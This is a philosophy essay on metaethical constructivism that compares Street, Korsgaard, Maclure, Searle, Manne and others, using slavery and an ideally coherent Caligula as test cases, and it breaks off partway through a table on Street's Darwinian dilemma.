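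O'Neill has a partial answer. If the planter's case for slavery appeals only to other planters, it has authority only for people who already share his assumptions, just as an appeal to scripture has authority only for believers. He has given the enslaved man no justification. This is a serious objection to a planter who claims to defend slavery by reason alone. But he might instead say that he owes the enslaved man no justification, and O'Neill would then need to explain why the plurality the planter must reason with includes everyone his actions affect.

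O'Neill admits that her defence of reason is circular, because we can assess reason only by using it. She denies that this is a fault, provided that people keep opening their claims to free and public criticism. Since they learn what reason requires by doing this, she thinks reason has a history, connected with the growth of toleration and mutual recognition. This history makes it easier to understand why abolition came so late. It also raises the question whether a slave society without such practices was failing to meet a standard of reason or did not yet have one. A Kantian has to say that it was failing, and cannot defend that answer by appealing only to practices the society lacked.

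## Street on value as what follows from a person's own valuing

Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that things are valuable because creatures value them, not the other way round. But she denies that valuing something commits anyone to morality. Her position is "Humean" because she thinks, as Hume did, that people cannot work out what to care about by reason alone. She therefore doesn't need the disputed steps in Korsgaard's argument. The drawback is that she has to say a slaveholder has no reason to stop if his values are consistent and none of them counts against slavery.

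### From a procedure to a point of view

Street defines constructivism in terms of the practical standpoint rather than a procedure such as Rawls's. On her definition, for something to be valuable is for its value to follow from the standpoint of a creature that already values things.

This definition can cover every value, including the equality that Rawls builds into his procedure. Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, explains that Street calls views like Rawls's "restricted" because they take some values as given. In Street's own "thoroughgoing" version, the standpoint consists of whatever a particular person takes to be good, bad or called for. The person can question any of these judgements, but only in light of the others.

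Street states the view in terms of reasons, holding that a fact gives someone a reason to act when, and because, her other judgements about reasons support the judgement that it does. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, notes that the relevant standpoint is that of the person whose reason it is, no matter who is talking about her. Suppose an abolitionist says that a certain planter has reason to free the people he owns, and a neighbour denies it. The planter's values determine which claim is true, so the two claims really do contradict each other.

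"Slavery is unjust" is harder to interpret, because it isn't about one person's reasons. According to Greif's *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (2025), Street assumes that all talk of what is good, right or just can be translated into talk of the reasons people have. The sentence would mean something like "people have strong reason not to own slaves and to abolish slavery", which might be true of one person and false of another. Street accepts that normative truth is always relative to somebody's practical point of view, and Greif concludes that Street has reinvented individual relativism. The label seems fair, but Street's account of how people can be wrong by the standards of their own values is more developed than the label suggests.

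### How one judgement follows from others

Street uses a travel example to explain what "follows" means. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a Harvard course handout, sets it out in detail. A woman says that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, meaning a reason that settles what to do. She knows that the only way to do so is by plane. Yet she says that she has no reason at all to get on one, not even a reason that her fear of flying outweighs.

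Street thinks that this woman doesn't really hold the first judgement. Someone who has never had children is not a parent at all, rather than a bad one. Similarly, someone who sees no reason to take what she knows is the only means to an end isn't judging that she has conclusive reason to reach that end. Perhaps the woman merely wishes she were in Rome.

There are other rules of this kind. Nobody can judge, with both thoughts clearly in mind, that a fact is a reason to do something and that it isn't. Someone who thinks that only a person's own conduct could justify taking away his liberty can't also think, while attending to the matter, that his ancestry justifies it. These are constitutive norms like Korsgaard's, but weaker, because they don't require anyone to value anything in particular.

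Street uses the rule about means to explain how people can have reasons they don't know about:

1. If someone judges that she has conclusive reason to reach an end, and is fully aware that a certain step is necessary, she must judge that she has a reason to take that step.
2. If the step is in fact necessary, she has a reason to take it by her own lights, even if she doesn't know that it is necessary.
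3. To have a reason by one's own lights is for the judgement that one has it to withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of one's other judgements.
4. According to constructivism, a judgement about one's reasons that withstands this scrutiny is true, so she has a reason to take the step.

*Applications in Metaethics* challenges the step to Street's conclusion with a case in which one person judges another's reasons. Suppose Anna judges that Ben has conclusive reason to get to Rome, and flying is the only way. From Anna's standpoint, Ben has a reason to fly. But it plainly doesn't follow that he has one, since Anna may be wrong about him. Something must explain why Anna's judgements settle what she herself has reason to do. The handout argues that this explanation requires a substantive assumption about reasons, although Street says she makes none.

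This objection shows that the Rome example illustrates constructivism but doesn't support it. Much of Street's argument for constructivism is negative. She writes that Humean constructivism is "what we are forced to" once realism and the Kantian version have failed. She bases her case against realism on evolution, so she gives readers who reject that case little reason to accept the fourth step.

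### Being wrong about one's own reasons

On Street's view, value comes from valuing, but not everything a person wants is good. The facts and the person's other values can each show that they are mistaken.

Greif retells Street's story of two very simple organisms, one that values only its own survival and one that values only its own death. Each comes across a plant that, unknown to it, is poisonous. The first has a reason not to eat the plant, however appetising it looks, and the second has a reason to eat it. Neither organism is mistaken in its basic value, because it has no other value that could count against that one, but either can be wrong about what to do.

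A person's values can conflict. In an example from the Harvard handout, Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and also conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. The chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. If every conclusive reason for an end gave her a conclusive reason for the means, she would have conclusive reason both to eat the chili and to leave it. Street resolves the conflict in favour of the deeper judgement. A judgement's depth depends on how strongly Beth holds it and how central it is to everything else she values. Beth presumably cares more about staying alive than about eating the chili, so she should leave it.

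This is sensible advice, but it is not obviously part of what valuing *is*. Greif imagines Joe, who values long-term health more than smoking but reasons from the weaker value and lights a cigarette. Joe may be irrational, but he still values things, whereas the woman who sees no reason to board a plane no longer judges that she must get to Rome. Street replies that the question is about Joe's reasons and that Joe is, in an important sense, to be identified with his strongest and most central values. This is plausible, but someone could deny it without misunderstanding the word "value", so Street seems to need a normative assumption that her official view doesn't allow.

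The rule about depth also applies to the 1780s planter who believes in a natural right to liberty but sees no reason to free his slaves. If his belief in liberty is deeper than his view about his slaves, that view is wrong. If he cares much more about his estate, the same reflection may show that he was wrong about liberty. So on Street's view, whether he has a reason to free them depends on what he values most deeply.

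What a person has reason to do may also depend on when one asks. Greif objects that Street's view doesn't allow people to evaluate their distant past selves. Suppose a slave trader gives up the trade in middle age and comes to think that he should never have entered it. On Street's view, if nothing he valued at twenty counted against the trade, he had no reason then to stay out of it, and his remorse rests on a mistake. He can regret what he did and work to undo it, but he can't truly say that he had reason to act differently. Most people would want to say that he did have reason, and he probably would too.

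A further problem is what determines which judgements follow from which. If the traveller's own opinion also determined this, she could avoid every mistake by denying that her judgement about Rome commits her to anything. But if facts independent of everyone's judgements determine it, some standards don't come from anybody's valuing. Sankaran proposes that the deliberation of a person's community fixes the content of her judgements, and so what they commit her to. This allows her to be mistaken, but it makes her reasons depend partly on other people. Maclure, who thinks Street is too individualistic, would welcome that result.

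### What does valuing as such commit anyone to?

Street presents Korsgaard as a constructivist of the same general kind who answers this question differently. A Kantian thinks certain moral conclusions follow from the standpoint of anyone who values anything. A Humean thinks only formal requirements do, such as the requirement to take the means to one's ends, and that everything else depends on the values a person happens to have. According to the handout, Korsgaard would probably not accept Street's description of her view, but the contrast is useful even if it simplifies that view.

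Street also has a general argument against deriving moral requirements from agency, which applies to claims like "if you are an agent, you must value your humanity". If this is a normative truth about what agents have reason to do, the Kantian has assumed the kind of independent truth that constructivists reject. If it is a conceptual truth, like "to be a parent, you must have children", it implies only that someone who doesn't value their humanity isn't an agent, not that they have a reason to value it. Enoch asked why anyone should care about being an agent. Street doesn't ask this, because she agrees with Kantians that reasons arise from the standpoint of agents, but she denies that the conditions for being an agent give an agent reasons.

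### The ideally coherent Caligula

The test case is an imaginary version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. He wants other people to suffer as much as possible and values nothing else. He is also ideally coherent, meaning he has made no mistake about the facts and none of his judgements conflict. He enjoys torturing people, and nobody can stop him. Does he have any reason not to torture them?

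A realist can say that he does. The pain of his victims counts against what he is doing, whether or not anything he values gives him grounds to care about it. His coherence shows only that a person can reason perfectly from terrible values. Most people would say this at first, and it is probably realists' strongest intuitive support.

Korsgaard must deny that such a person could exist. If valuing anything commits Caligula to valuing humanity, then he is less coherent than described, and enough reflection would reveal a conflict in his values. This gives the right verdict on his conduct, but only if her argument works. As with the slaveholders, it also seems to misidentify the fault.

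Street accepts that such a Caligula is conceivable and that he would have conclusive reason to torture people for fun. Other people's reasons depend on their own values, though, and nearly everyone values things that give them strong reason to stop him, by force if necessary. Street can still disapprove of him and call him cruel and dangerous, but she can't say that he is making a mistake or that he has a reason to stop which he fails to see.

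This concession may make little practical difference. If a realist tells Caligula that he has a reason to stop, Caligula will carry on, and someone will still have to stop him by force. But realists are making a claim about what is true, and that claim still matters even if he ignores it. Many people who condemn torture think they are saying something about the torturer's reasons as well as their own.

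Street isn't alarmed by this relativism. Real people are not much like Caligula, and Guardo reports that she thinks human beings share many reasons because they share a human nature, though nothing guaranteed that they would. She also compares morality to love. A father might easily have had different children, or none, but this doesn't make his love for the children he has feel optional or give him less reason to look after them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Michael Bratman's objection that love's power to move people is different from its authority. An infatuated man may feel compelled to follow a woman home and have no reason to do it. Street can answer that his infatuation wouldn't survive scrutiny in light of his other values. This is a good answer about the infatuated man, but it doesn't help with Caligula, whose love of cruelty would survive the same scrutiny.

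Caligula is useful because he is so extreme, but this also makes him a poor model of a slaveholder. Many slaveholders loved their families, professed Christianity and hated being under anyone's power themselves. It is quite likely that many of them had values from which the wrongness of slavery followed, and Street can say that those men were mistaken. What Caligula shows is that, on her view, this was a matter of luck. (A whole society of Caligulas would raise a further difficulty, since nobody in it would have values that gave them reason to object.)

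### Attempts to avoid the result

Some philosophers with Humean sympathies want to keep Street's starting point without accepting her verdict. Philosophers are still discussing the case, for example in Michael Gill's *Humean Constructivism and the Authoritative Ought* (2025).

James Lenman combines an expressivist account of moral judgements with a constructivist account of what justifies them. He thinks people work out moral reasons by deliberating together over time, as free and equal members of a community. To take part, a person has to bring his commitments into some order, so that what he agrees to today still counts tomorrow. On this account Caligula's failure is political, because nobody could share a community with him on terms they would accept, and there need not be anything wrong with his reflection.

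Lenman's proposal explains much better than Street's why morality is something people do together. It also explains what was wrong with slaveholders who debated the future of slavery among themselves without consulting the people they owned. But the explanation relies on the ideal of free and equal deliberation, which Caligula doesn't share. As an expressivist, Lenman is willing to defend this ideal as a moral commitment of his own. But he hasn't shown that Caligula has a reason to accept it, and a constructivist would have to show this to avoid Street's verdict.

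Dale Dorsey looks for the missing standard in human nature. His "perfectionist" constructivism, published in 2018, is inspired by Hume's writing on taste. Hume thought that good critics, who are experienced and unprejudiced, provide a standard by which other people's taste can be wrong. Dorsey similarly thinks that humanity's shared evaluative nature is the source of some moral reasons that apply to everyone. Agreement among people whose sentiments are "in a sound state" is evidence of what that nature requires. On this view, these reasons apply to Caligula because he is human, and he defeats himself by acting against his nature as a social being.

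Dorsey needs to explain what makes sentiments sound. In a society where respectable people watched slave auctions without distress, their agreement would have been evidence in favour of slavery. Dorsey will want to say that custom or self-interest had corrupted their feelings, but he then needs a way to identify corruption that doesn't already assume slavery is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people might converge for irrelevant reasons, and that Dorsey rules out different but equally valid moralities. It also notes that his view comes closer to realism, because human nature doesn't depend on what a particular agent constructs. An appeal to human nature also wouldn't apply to a Caligula of another species.

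Julia Driver starts from sociability too. Creatures who live together and sympathise with one another need general rules to correct their partial feelings, much as people correct for distance when they judge how large something is. This plausibly explains why human beings feel pressure to be impartial, but not yet why someone who lacks sympathy should give in to it.

### Can a Humean stop at means and ends?

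Kantians can also reply that Street has already granted them what they need. This reply, which owes a good deal to the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, starts from her own rule about means:

1. Anyone who has an end has a reason to take the necessary means to it.
2. Some things are necessary means to any end whatever, such as being alive and having some freedom of action.
3. So every agent has a reason to want these things, whatever else the agent values.

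Such a reason would be categorical, meaning it doesn't depend on which ends a person has. It also answers Street's dilemma about "must". The requirement comes from applying the rule about means to one's own ends, so it is not an independent normative truth. It also gives people reasons, which the definition of a parent does not. If Street accepts the rule, she has to accept categorical reasons and become a Kantian. If she rejects it, she loses her own account of how reasons follow from values. Since she has already rejected realism, she would then be a sceptic about all reasons.

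The argument shows that Humeans shouldn't deny that some reasons hold from every standpoint. But the reasons it yields are very limited. A person who wants to die needs to be alive only long enough to kill himself, so the argument gives him no reason to live longer. It is also unclear how much freedom every end requires, since people pursue some ends even in prison.

More importantly, these reasons concern only the agent's own life and freedom. Caligula has reason to stay alive and free because he can't torture anyone otherwise. A Kantian must also show that what gives him a reason to protect his own agency gives him a reason to protect his victims' agency. That was the disputed step in Korsgaard's argument, and the rule about means doesn't supply it. So Street can accept the whole argument from that rule and remain a Humean, because it doesn't show that morality follows from valuing as such,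 which is what she denied.

### Street's ethics of compassion

In 2016 Street herself looked for something more universal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that ethics could be objective, without any mysterious facts, if every agent faced the same problem and morality were the best or only solution to it. She has in mind the problem of loss, which arises because anyone who values things becomes attached to them, and they can be damaged or taken away. Agents with any values at all would face this problem, so it doesn't depend on a shared human nature.

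Street's solution draws on Buddhism. A person can stop identifying with her particular history and desires and identify instead with what Street calls "the standpoint of pure awareness". This is the point of view of a bare subject, the "one who is aware", and it has no attachments to lose. It doesn't belong to any one creature, so someone who occupies it has no basis for treating her own suffering as more important than anyone else's. Street calls the result an ethics of compassion, and she doesn't use the concepts of right, wrong and obligation.

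Caligula does face this problem, since his victims will run out and he will grow old, but it isn't clear that he has reason to accept this solution. He values other people's suffering, and giving up his attachments is not a means to that. The standpoint of pure awareness might bring him peace, but he would lose the values he began with, and by those values this would be a disaster. Some ordinary people would refuse as well. A mother may, without being confused about anything, prefer a love that exposes her to grief over a calm that doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry, that such an impersonal standpoint alienates people from the first-person point of view from which they live. It also isn't obvious why pure awareness should lead to compassion, since someone with no attachments might simply watch others suffer.

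Guardo examines another universal claim Street made in 2016, that constructivism itself follows from every possible practical standpoint. Street's argument relies on ordinary standards of evidence. But she is also a constructivist about reasons for belief, so those standards apply to a person only if that person's own judgements support them. Guardo imagines Shannon, who thinks one shouldn't draw even a well-supported conclusion if it would make one severely depressed, and the argument doesn't work from her standpoint. Guardo thinks this barely weakens Street's position, because actual philosophers do accept ordinary standards of evidence. That seems right, but it means Street can appeal only to standards that people happen to share, as she does with morality.

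The ethics of compassion also changes what Street can say about slavery. From the standpoint of pure awareness, the suffering of the enslaved matters as much as anyone's, which is a strong ground for ending slavery. But people who condemn slavery usually also mean that the enslaved had a claim to freedom and that their owners wronged them by denying it. Someone who has given up the concepts of right, wrong and obligation cannot say this. Freeing a woman from attachment and loss is not enough if her child has been sold, because she is owed her child back.

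## Contextual constructivism and values made by shared practice

A mother whose child has been sold has a claim against particular people. On Street's view, though, the planter has reason to return the child only if his own values support it. Maclure thinks she neglects how people get most of their values from one another. They inherit values, argue about them and write them into law. He therefore replaces her individual standpoint with a collective one and traces societies' most general principles to their history. He also says more than Street about how people can reason from the values they already have.

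### A standpoint that people share

Maclure objects that Street lets a person's own judgements set the standard by which that person can be mistaken. He accepts that everyone has a practical standpoint but argues that nobody builds one alone. A child born in Canada today grows up among people who believe that all human beings have equal dignity and that child abuse is unconscionable, and under laws that reflect both beliefs. She will probably share these beliefs before she can defend them, and the norms will still be in force if she later rejects them.

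Maclure calls this shared body of norms and judgements the collective practical standpoint, and no individual can repeal it. A man who abuses his children violates norms that apply to him whatever he values, and other people will blame him and probably prosecute him. Maclure adds that such norms give people a reason to comply, though other reasons may outweigh it.

Maclure's view therefore seems to give Caligula a reason to stop torturing people, which Street's does not, provided he lives among people whose practices forbid torture. Maclure also says that an ideally coherent Caligula is conceivable but highly improbable. Everyone grows up in a moral context that shapes what they value, so it would take something like mental illness to produce such a person. That is psychologically plausible, but it doesn't answer Street's question about what would be true of Caligula if he existed.

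The claim that shared norms give Caligula a reason answers her question, but it needs more defence than Maclure offers. The philosopher Philippa Foot pointed out in 1972 that etiquette rules apply even to people who don't care about them. A guest who eats with his fingers at a formal dinner has broken a rule, but it doesn't follow that he has any reason to pick up a fork. Maclure has to say why the rule against torture is different. If the difference is that people will punish Caligula, he has a reason only when they can catch him. If the difference is that the rule protects people from terrible pain, a realist will agree, and add that the pain would count against torture even if there were no rule.

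It is also harder to say what follows from a collective standpoint than from an individual one. For Street, when one person's values conflict, the deeper value prevails, but a society has no single set of deepest values. Virginia in 1850 included both planters and the people they enslaved, and many of its citizens revered a Declaration of Independence that their laws contradicted. Maclure regards this variety as an advantage because it usually gives people grounds within their own society for criticising its institutions. He also denies that the majority decides what is right, so he relies on a theory of justification to determine which of the conflicting judgements prevail.

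### Reasoning about assisted dying

The theory is coherentism, which holds that moral beliefs need no first principle because they support one another, as in reflective equilibrium. Street also appeals to coherence, but Maclure thinks she is vague about how it works, and he uses the example of assisted dying to show how it might.

People who argue about assisted dying from abstract principles soon get stuck, because one side cites autonomy, the other cites the right to life, and neither principle settles which should give way. Maclure looks instead for judgements at every level of generality that are already secure in countries like Canada:

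1. A mentally competent patient may refuse treatment, even if she will die without it.
2. Doctors should not press aggressive treatment on dying patients, so the right to life doesn't entitle them to ignore what a patient wants.
3. Doctors may put terminally ill patients into a coma to relieve their pain. This is palliative sedation, and in some cases it continues until the patient dies.
4. People have to work out for themselves what a good life is, and what a good death is.

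Maclure concludes that it is inconsistent to accept all this and still refuse help in dying to competent people with serious and incurable diseases. Opponents may say that legalisation would start a slippery slope, or that dying people cannot choose rationally. He doubts that anyone could build an equally strong case from these objections, though he says his aim is to illustrate the method, not to settle the question.

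The method improves the argument, since an opponent now has to say which judgement she rejects or how assisted dying differs from the accepted cases. But she can appeal to a familiar distinction, which Maclure leaves out, between killing a patient and letting an illness kill them. Many doctors and lawyers accept it. When a doctor switches off a ventilator at the patient's request, the illness causes the death. When a doctor sedates a patient, the aim is to relieve pain. A doctor who gives a lethal injection intends the patient to die. This distinction is a considered judgement too, and someone who adds it to the list can accept all four of the others and oppose assisted dying without contradicting herself. Maclure could reply that the patient's choice matters more than the distinction, and he may be right. But he would then be weighing one accepted judgement against another, and coherence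 alone doesn't determine which matters more.

Maclure admits that people can often reasonably draw more than one conclusion from the principles and judgements they trust. He is convinced, for example, that equality, fairness and freedom of conscience sometimes require exemptions for people's conscientious beliefs, but he acknowledges that neither the public nor political philosophers agree. He criticises Kantian procedures for leaving hard cases undecided. His own method also leaves some undecided, although it gives people more to draw on when they argue about them.

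As with the Kantian procedures, undecided cases raise a question about truth as well as method. Maclure presents coherence as a theory of justification, but he also writes that, for coherentists, truth depends on how well our judgements fit together. If that is his own view, and opposite conclusions about assisted dying fit equally well, it is hard to see how only one could be true. Maclure might say instead that coherence only justifies moral claims and that shared practice makes them true. In that case there may be no truth about assisted dying until a society has settled its practice, and people who argue about it beforehand are trying to establish a value, though most of them think they are finding out what is right. Once a country has legalised assisted dying and become used to it, its acceptance becomes one of the judgements from which people reason, so the practice helps to justify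 itself.

### Where the principles come from

Maclure also argues that coherence can show which conclusions fit our principles but cannot explain how we came to have those principles, and that even Caligula's beliefs are coherent.

Maclure doubts that a principle such as equality merely sums up many particular judgements, including the condemnation of slavery and of religious persecution, because reformers have needed principles to change people's judgements about particular cases. Mary Wollstonecraft used the ideals of the Enlightenment to show that her society treated women unjustly, and Martin Luther King used American ideals to show the same about the treatment of Black Americans. People do revise their understanding of a principle as new cases come up, as when they conclude that treating disabled people equally can require treating them differently, but they must already have the principle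 to revise it.

Maclure calls his explanation historical intersubjectivity. He accepts that evolution favoured the first rules of cooperation, but those rules mainly served members of the same group, and equal dignity belongs to strangers as well. He attributes what evolution doesn't explain to people forming intentions together, making commitments, disagreeing and demanding justice. He emphasises struggle because people who benefit from an arrangement are good at rationalising it. Those it harms usually have to resist before others reconsider it, as Indigenous peoples in Canada did over residential schools.

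Shared practice can produce a value that nobody intended. Maclure cites Hegel's remark that people who pursue their own interests also bring about things they did not plan. The English barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215 were mostly protecting their own privileges, but later generations appealed to it on behalf of people whom the barons would have treated as serfs.

This is a better account than Street's of how anyone came to value equal dignity. It is unclear whether it also explains what that value *is*, since a realist could say that the struggle led people to notice something that was already true. Maclure concedes that he has not refuted realism or the Kantian view. He argues that his own view is more parsimonious, since history and sociology already describe how moral outlooks change and he sees no need to add independent moral facts. But a theory without such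 facts still has to explain how a value can exist at all, and for this Maclure relies on a comparison with money.

### Banknotes and equal dignity

The comparison comes from the American philosopher John Searle. A pocket knife cuts because of its physical structure, but nothing in the physics of a twenty-euro note enables it to pay for lunch. Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, says that the note has a "status function", a function it can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. His formula for such cases is:

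**X counts as Y in context C.**

For the banknote, X is a piece of paper that the proper authority has issued, Y is money, and C is the set of countries that use the euro. The formula can also apply to its own results. Making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, uttering that sentence can count as making a promise, and making the right sort of promise can count as getting married. Such a series gives people rights and duties they did not have before. Searle calls these "deontic powers" and thinks they give people reasons that don't depend on what they want. For example, a borrower has a reason to repay a loan even if he would rather keep the money.

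Searle later allowed for cases that fit the formula less neatly. Most money now exists only as bank records, so there is no piece of paper to serve as X. A group can also make Sally its boss without any existing rule, by refusing to decide anything until she arrives. These cases help Maclure, because a value is not a physical object and no one enacted equal dignity on a particular day.

To apply the formula to equal dignity, let X be any human being, Y someone with equal dignity, and C a society such as present-day Canada. The status brings rights, including the right not to be owned. "Slavery is unjust" is then true in that society because slavery denies people a right that comes with their status. Burman explains in *The ontology of human rights and obligations* that Searle himself regards being human as a status that carries rights, much as being married does.

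For Maclure, individuals can be wrong about equal dignity, as they can about money, so an official who thinks that some citizens have less dignity than others is mistaken. The comparison with money also shows why one person's dissent doesn't change a value, while forceful and widespread criticism can. It makes values less mysterious too, since, as Searle points out, nobody dismisses the belief in money as nonsense.

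This account works less well for rights that people don't yet recognise. In *Status functions and institutional facts*, Searle says that institutional facts exist only insofar as people represent them as existing. But many people think human rights exist whether or not anyone recognises them. Burman's *A Critique of the Status Function Account of Human Rights* begins with Searle's puzzle about whether the right to free speech came into existence during the European Enlightenment, or whether people then recognised a right that everyone had always had. Frank Hindriks objects in *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* that collective acceptance cannot account for rights that people have before anyone recognises them.

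Searle tries to keep both answers to the puzzle by distinguishing two senses of "exist". Burman replies that his solution works for particular instances of a right but not for the right in general. For example, in 1841 kidnappers seized Solomon Northup, a free man from New York, and slave traders sold him in the South, where owners held him as a slave for about twelve years. He was legally free throughout, because he met the conditions of a rule that people accepted. Most of those enslaved alongside him had no such rule to appeal to. When abolitionists said that these people also had a right to freedom, they meant a right that did not depend on whether people in Louisiana accepted it, and Searle's formula provides no such right.

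Another difficulty is that slavery fits the formula just as well. In 1662 Virginia's legislature decided that children would inherit their mother's status, so a child born to an enslaved woman counted as a slave in Virginia. This status also came with deontic powers, such as the owner's power to sell the child. So the institutional structure of equal dignity cannot show that it has any moral authority that the status of slave lacked. Maclure claims only that values are *closer* to institutional facts than to the facts of natural science, which leaves room for differences. But he needs to explain why one practice creates a value and another creates only power.

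### What one does

Kate Manne, an Australian philosopher, offers the beginnings of an answer in a 2013 chapter that Maclure draws on. She defends what she calls intersubjectivism, the view that some reasons arise directly from social practices. These reasons come from "what one does", for example as a friend or colleague, rather than from facts independent of us or from an individual's desires.

Manne's earlier thesis, *Not by Reasons Alone* (2011), argues that an idea like friendship contains a code of conduct, with rules such as "Friends help each other out" and "You don't snitch on your friends". Someone who knows what a friend is can follow the code without asking what reason they have to do so. In Manne's later view, the practice of friendship gives them that reason, so they should keep a friend's secret because that is what friends do, even if they would enjoy telling it.

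Kantians also base morality on relations between people, but they ask what people could agree to under ideal conditions. The parties in Rawls's original position, for example, don't know who their friends are or what century they live in. Manne is concerned with practices that people actually take part in. These took shape through long negotiation and are "entirely man-made, but not by any one man or woman". This makes it easier to see why the reasons matter to the people who have them. But the Kantian's ideal conditions also exclude bad practices, which Manne has to exclude in some other way.

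Slaveholding societies had their own rules about what one does, such as returning a neighbour's runaway slave. Dular (2017), in *Knowing Better, Reasoning Together*, objects that a person surely doesn't have reason to act as a slave merely because she is caught up in the practice of slavery. She may have reason to obey to avoid a whipping, but that reason comes from her interest in not being hurt.

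Manne replies that a practice gives people reasons only if it is conducive to human flourishing at large, which she takes to be the aim of social practices. Dular finds it hard to believe that segregation or sex trafficking has this aim. She adds that if total flourishing is what counts, a practice that benefits most people could still give reasons to the minority it oppresses. Manne is also inclined to require that a practice not be prone to cause serious suffering to anyone in the moral community, which would exclude slavery. But as Dular says, the supposed aim of social practices does not explain this added requirement, which looks like an independent moral standard.

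Dular proposes that only an idealised form of a practice gives people reasons, one in which every role has equal power over how the practice distributes rights and responsibilities. If enslaved people had as much say as planters over the rules of a plantation, they would abolish slavery there. The proposal gets the right result, but it assumes equality at the start, as Rawls did, and doesn't show how equality could arise from practice.

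Maclure's version differs from Manne's in its emphasis on resistance. On his view, escapes, revolts and petitions against slavery were as much a part of American social practice as slave auctions. That makes it unlikely that all of a society's practices will support its worst institution, but it doesn't explain why the petitions should count for more than the auctions.

### Other ways of basing morality on society

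David Copp's society-centred theory, set out in *Morality, Normativity, and Society* (1995), avoids some of these problems because it doesn't rely on what people currently accept. It holds, roughly, that moral claims depend on the code that it would be rational for a society to adopt, given its members' values and its own needs, such as peaceful cooperation. Virginians could then be wrong about slavery even if nearly all of them approved of it, because a code that permitted slavery might serve their society badly. But the theory makes the case against slavery depend on what is good for Virginia, when the obvious objection is what slavery does to the people enslaved.

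Samuel (2022), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, is more concerned with why social norms should have authority over us. He thinks metaethicists have to avoid two kinds of alienation. Realists risk alienating people from moral facts, as Korsgaard complained. She and other Kantians avoid this by deriving morality from an agent's relation to herself, but they then risk alienating her from other people. If someone promises himself to smile at strangers more often and then scowls at one, he has broken a promise to himself, not to the stranger. A planter's duty not to own people can't be like that, because he wrongs the woman he enslaves and doesn't merely fall short of a standard he has set himself.

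Samuel's solution, taken from the German philosophers Fichte and Hegel, is that nobody can be an agent alone. People learn to step back from their inclinations because others, whose judgement they already take seriously, challenge what they do. This recognition of others has to be mutual in a strong sense. When two friends watch a sunset together, each experiences it as watching with the other, which is more than two people happening to watch the same sunset.

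Recognition in this abstract sense doesn't tell anyone what to do until it takes a particular form. In Samuel's example, a stranger who wanders into a courtroom and describes the crime is not a witness, because the judge and the lawyers have not recognised him as one. Samuel thinks that being a person with equal standing is also a position in a community, which people created by extending first a religious and then a civic idea of equality. He calls this achievement "hard-won and still-incomplete". His account of where equality came from is therefore similar to Maclure's, but he adds a reason, missing from Maclure's treatment of Caligula, why the norms of a shared life are not simply other people's rules. If Samuel is right, Caligula could not have become someone who acts for reasons without first taking other people seriously.

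But that doesn't settle how Caligula must treat them, or how planters had to treat the people they owned. Samuel himself mentions Jesuits in early America who recognised the people they had enslaved as human by baptising them, but continued to own them. He expects morality to come from the social forms that recognition takes, and some of those forms are oppressive. He admits that the "apparent conservatism" of his view will make people who cannot identify with their society uneasy, and says of their predicament, "The solution, I fear, is not more metaethics." This is candid, but an enslaved woman in Virginia might reasonably want to know whether she was right about slavery and her society wrong.

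Julian (2017), in *Objectivity and Intersubjectivity in Moral Philosophy*, faces a similar difficulty. He argues that morality gets its authority from the authority people grant one another to make claims within relationships of mutual recognition. Slaveholders granted very little of this authority to the people they enslaved, so Julian has to explain how enslaved people's claims could bind slaveholders. He accepts that he must account for the sense in which morality is not contingent.

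### Discovering what people have made

Many realists would say that none of these theories accurately describes what moral thinking is like. Someone who comes to see that slavery is unjust feels that she has discovered something, not that she is proposing a new rule.

Maclure largely agrees. Once a society has established certain principles, individuals are born into them and cannot change them at will. Much then follows logically from those principles. If public authorities should treat people as equals whatever their ethnicity, racial slavery is unjust, even if nobody has yet drawn that conclusion. Maclure says it is better to call such conclusions discoveries than constructions. Similarly, people made up the rules of chess but had to discover that a king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king.

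Larmore, who believes that reality itself contains reasons, would want more. Maclure quotes him describing "an objective order of reasons of which we are not ourselves the authors". Maclure can accept this if "we" means each of us individually, since no individual created equal dignity, just as no individual created the English language. But Larmore adds that we don't institute the authority of these reasons, and he evidently means that human beings together don't institute it either. Maclure thinks that human beings did institute it, over many centuries.

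Chess players can discover what follows from the rules, but they need some purpose outside the game to discover that the rules ought to have been different. Realists think abolitionists made this more radical kind of discovery, that people had been entitled to equal treatment even where no established principle required it. Maclure can explain how people discover the consequences of equality once they accept it, but on his view there was no earlier fact about equality for them to discover. He says his theory is compatible with one of the most attractive ideas in realism, but it is compatible only with the part about discovering what accepted values imply, which realists and constructivists had least reason to dispute.

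His reply does weaken one argument for realism, though. If people would seem to discover moral truths on either view, that experience is no reason to prefer realism. Maclure still needs a reason to think there is no independent order of reasons behind the one people have made. He relies on parsimony and on Street's argument that, given how evolution has shaped human values, it would be a striking coincidence if they matched independent moral facts.

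## Does evolution count against moral realism?

Maclure leaves much of the case against realism to an argument that Street calls the Darwinian dilemma. Street accepts that people have a good deal of moral knowledge. She argues that realists can't explain how they got it, given where human values came from. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which evaluative judgements people make.
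2. If some evaluative truths are stance-independent, this influence either had some relation to those truths or had none.
3. If it had none, most of our evaluative judgements are probably mistaken.
4. If it had some, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths.
5. There is a better scientific explanation of our judgements, which doesn't mention such truths.
6. So realists must accept either a sweeping scepticism or a bad scientific explanation.

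Street offers the argument conditionally, because the first premise relies on evolutionary psychology, which is often speculative. She thinks the premise is secure in outline, even if not in detail.

### What selection did to human values

Some values would be disastrous for an animal to act on. A creature that was attracted to danger would walk off cliffs, and one that saw kinship as a reason to attack would kill its own young. Neither would leave many descendants. Street lists six judgements that are common across times and cultures, and compares them with reversals that hardly anyone accepts:

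| Common judgement | Reversal |
|---|---|
| If something would help you survive, that is a reason to do it. | That is a reason not to do it. |
| If something would benefit a relative, that is a reason to do it. | That is a reason not to do it. |
| We owe more to our own children than to strangers. | We owe more to strangers. |
| If someone treats you well, you have reason to treat them well. | You have reason to harm them. |
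| Altruistic people deserve praise and reward. | They deserve dislike and punishment. |
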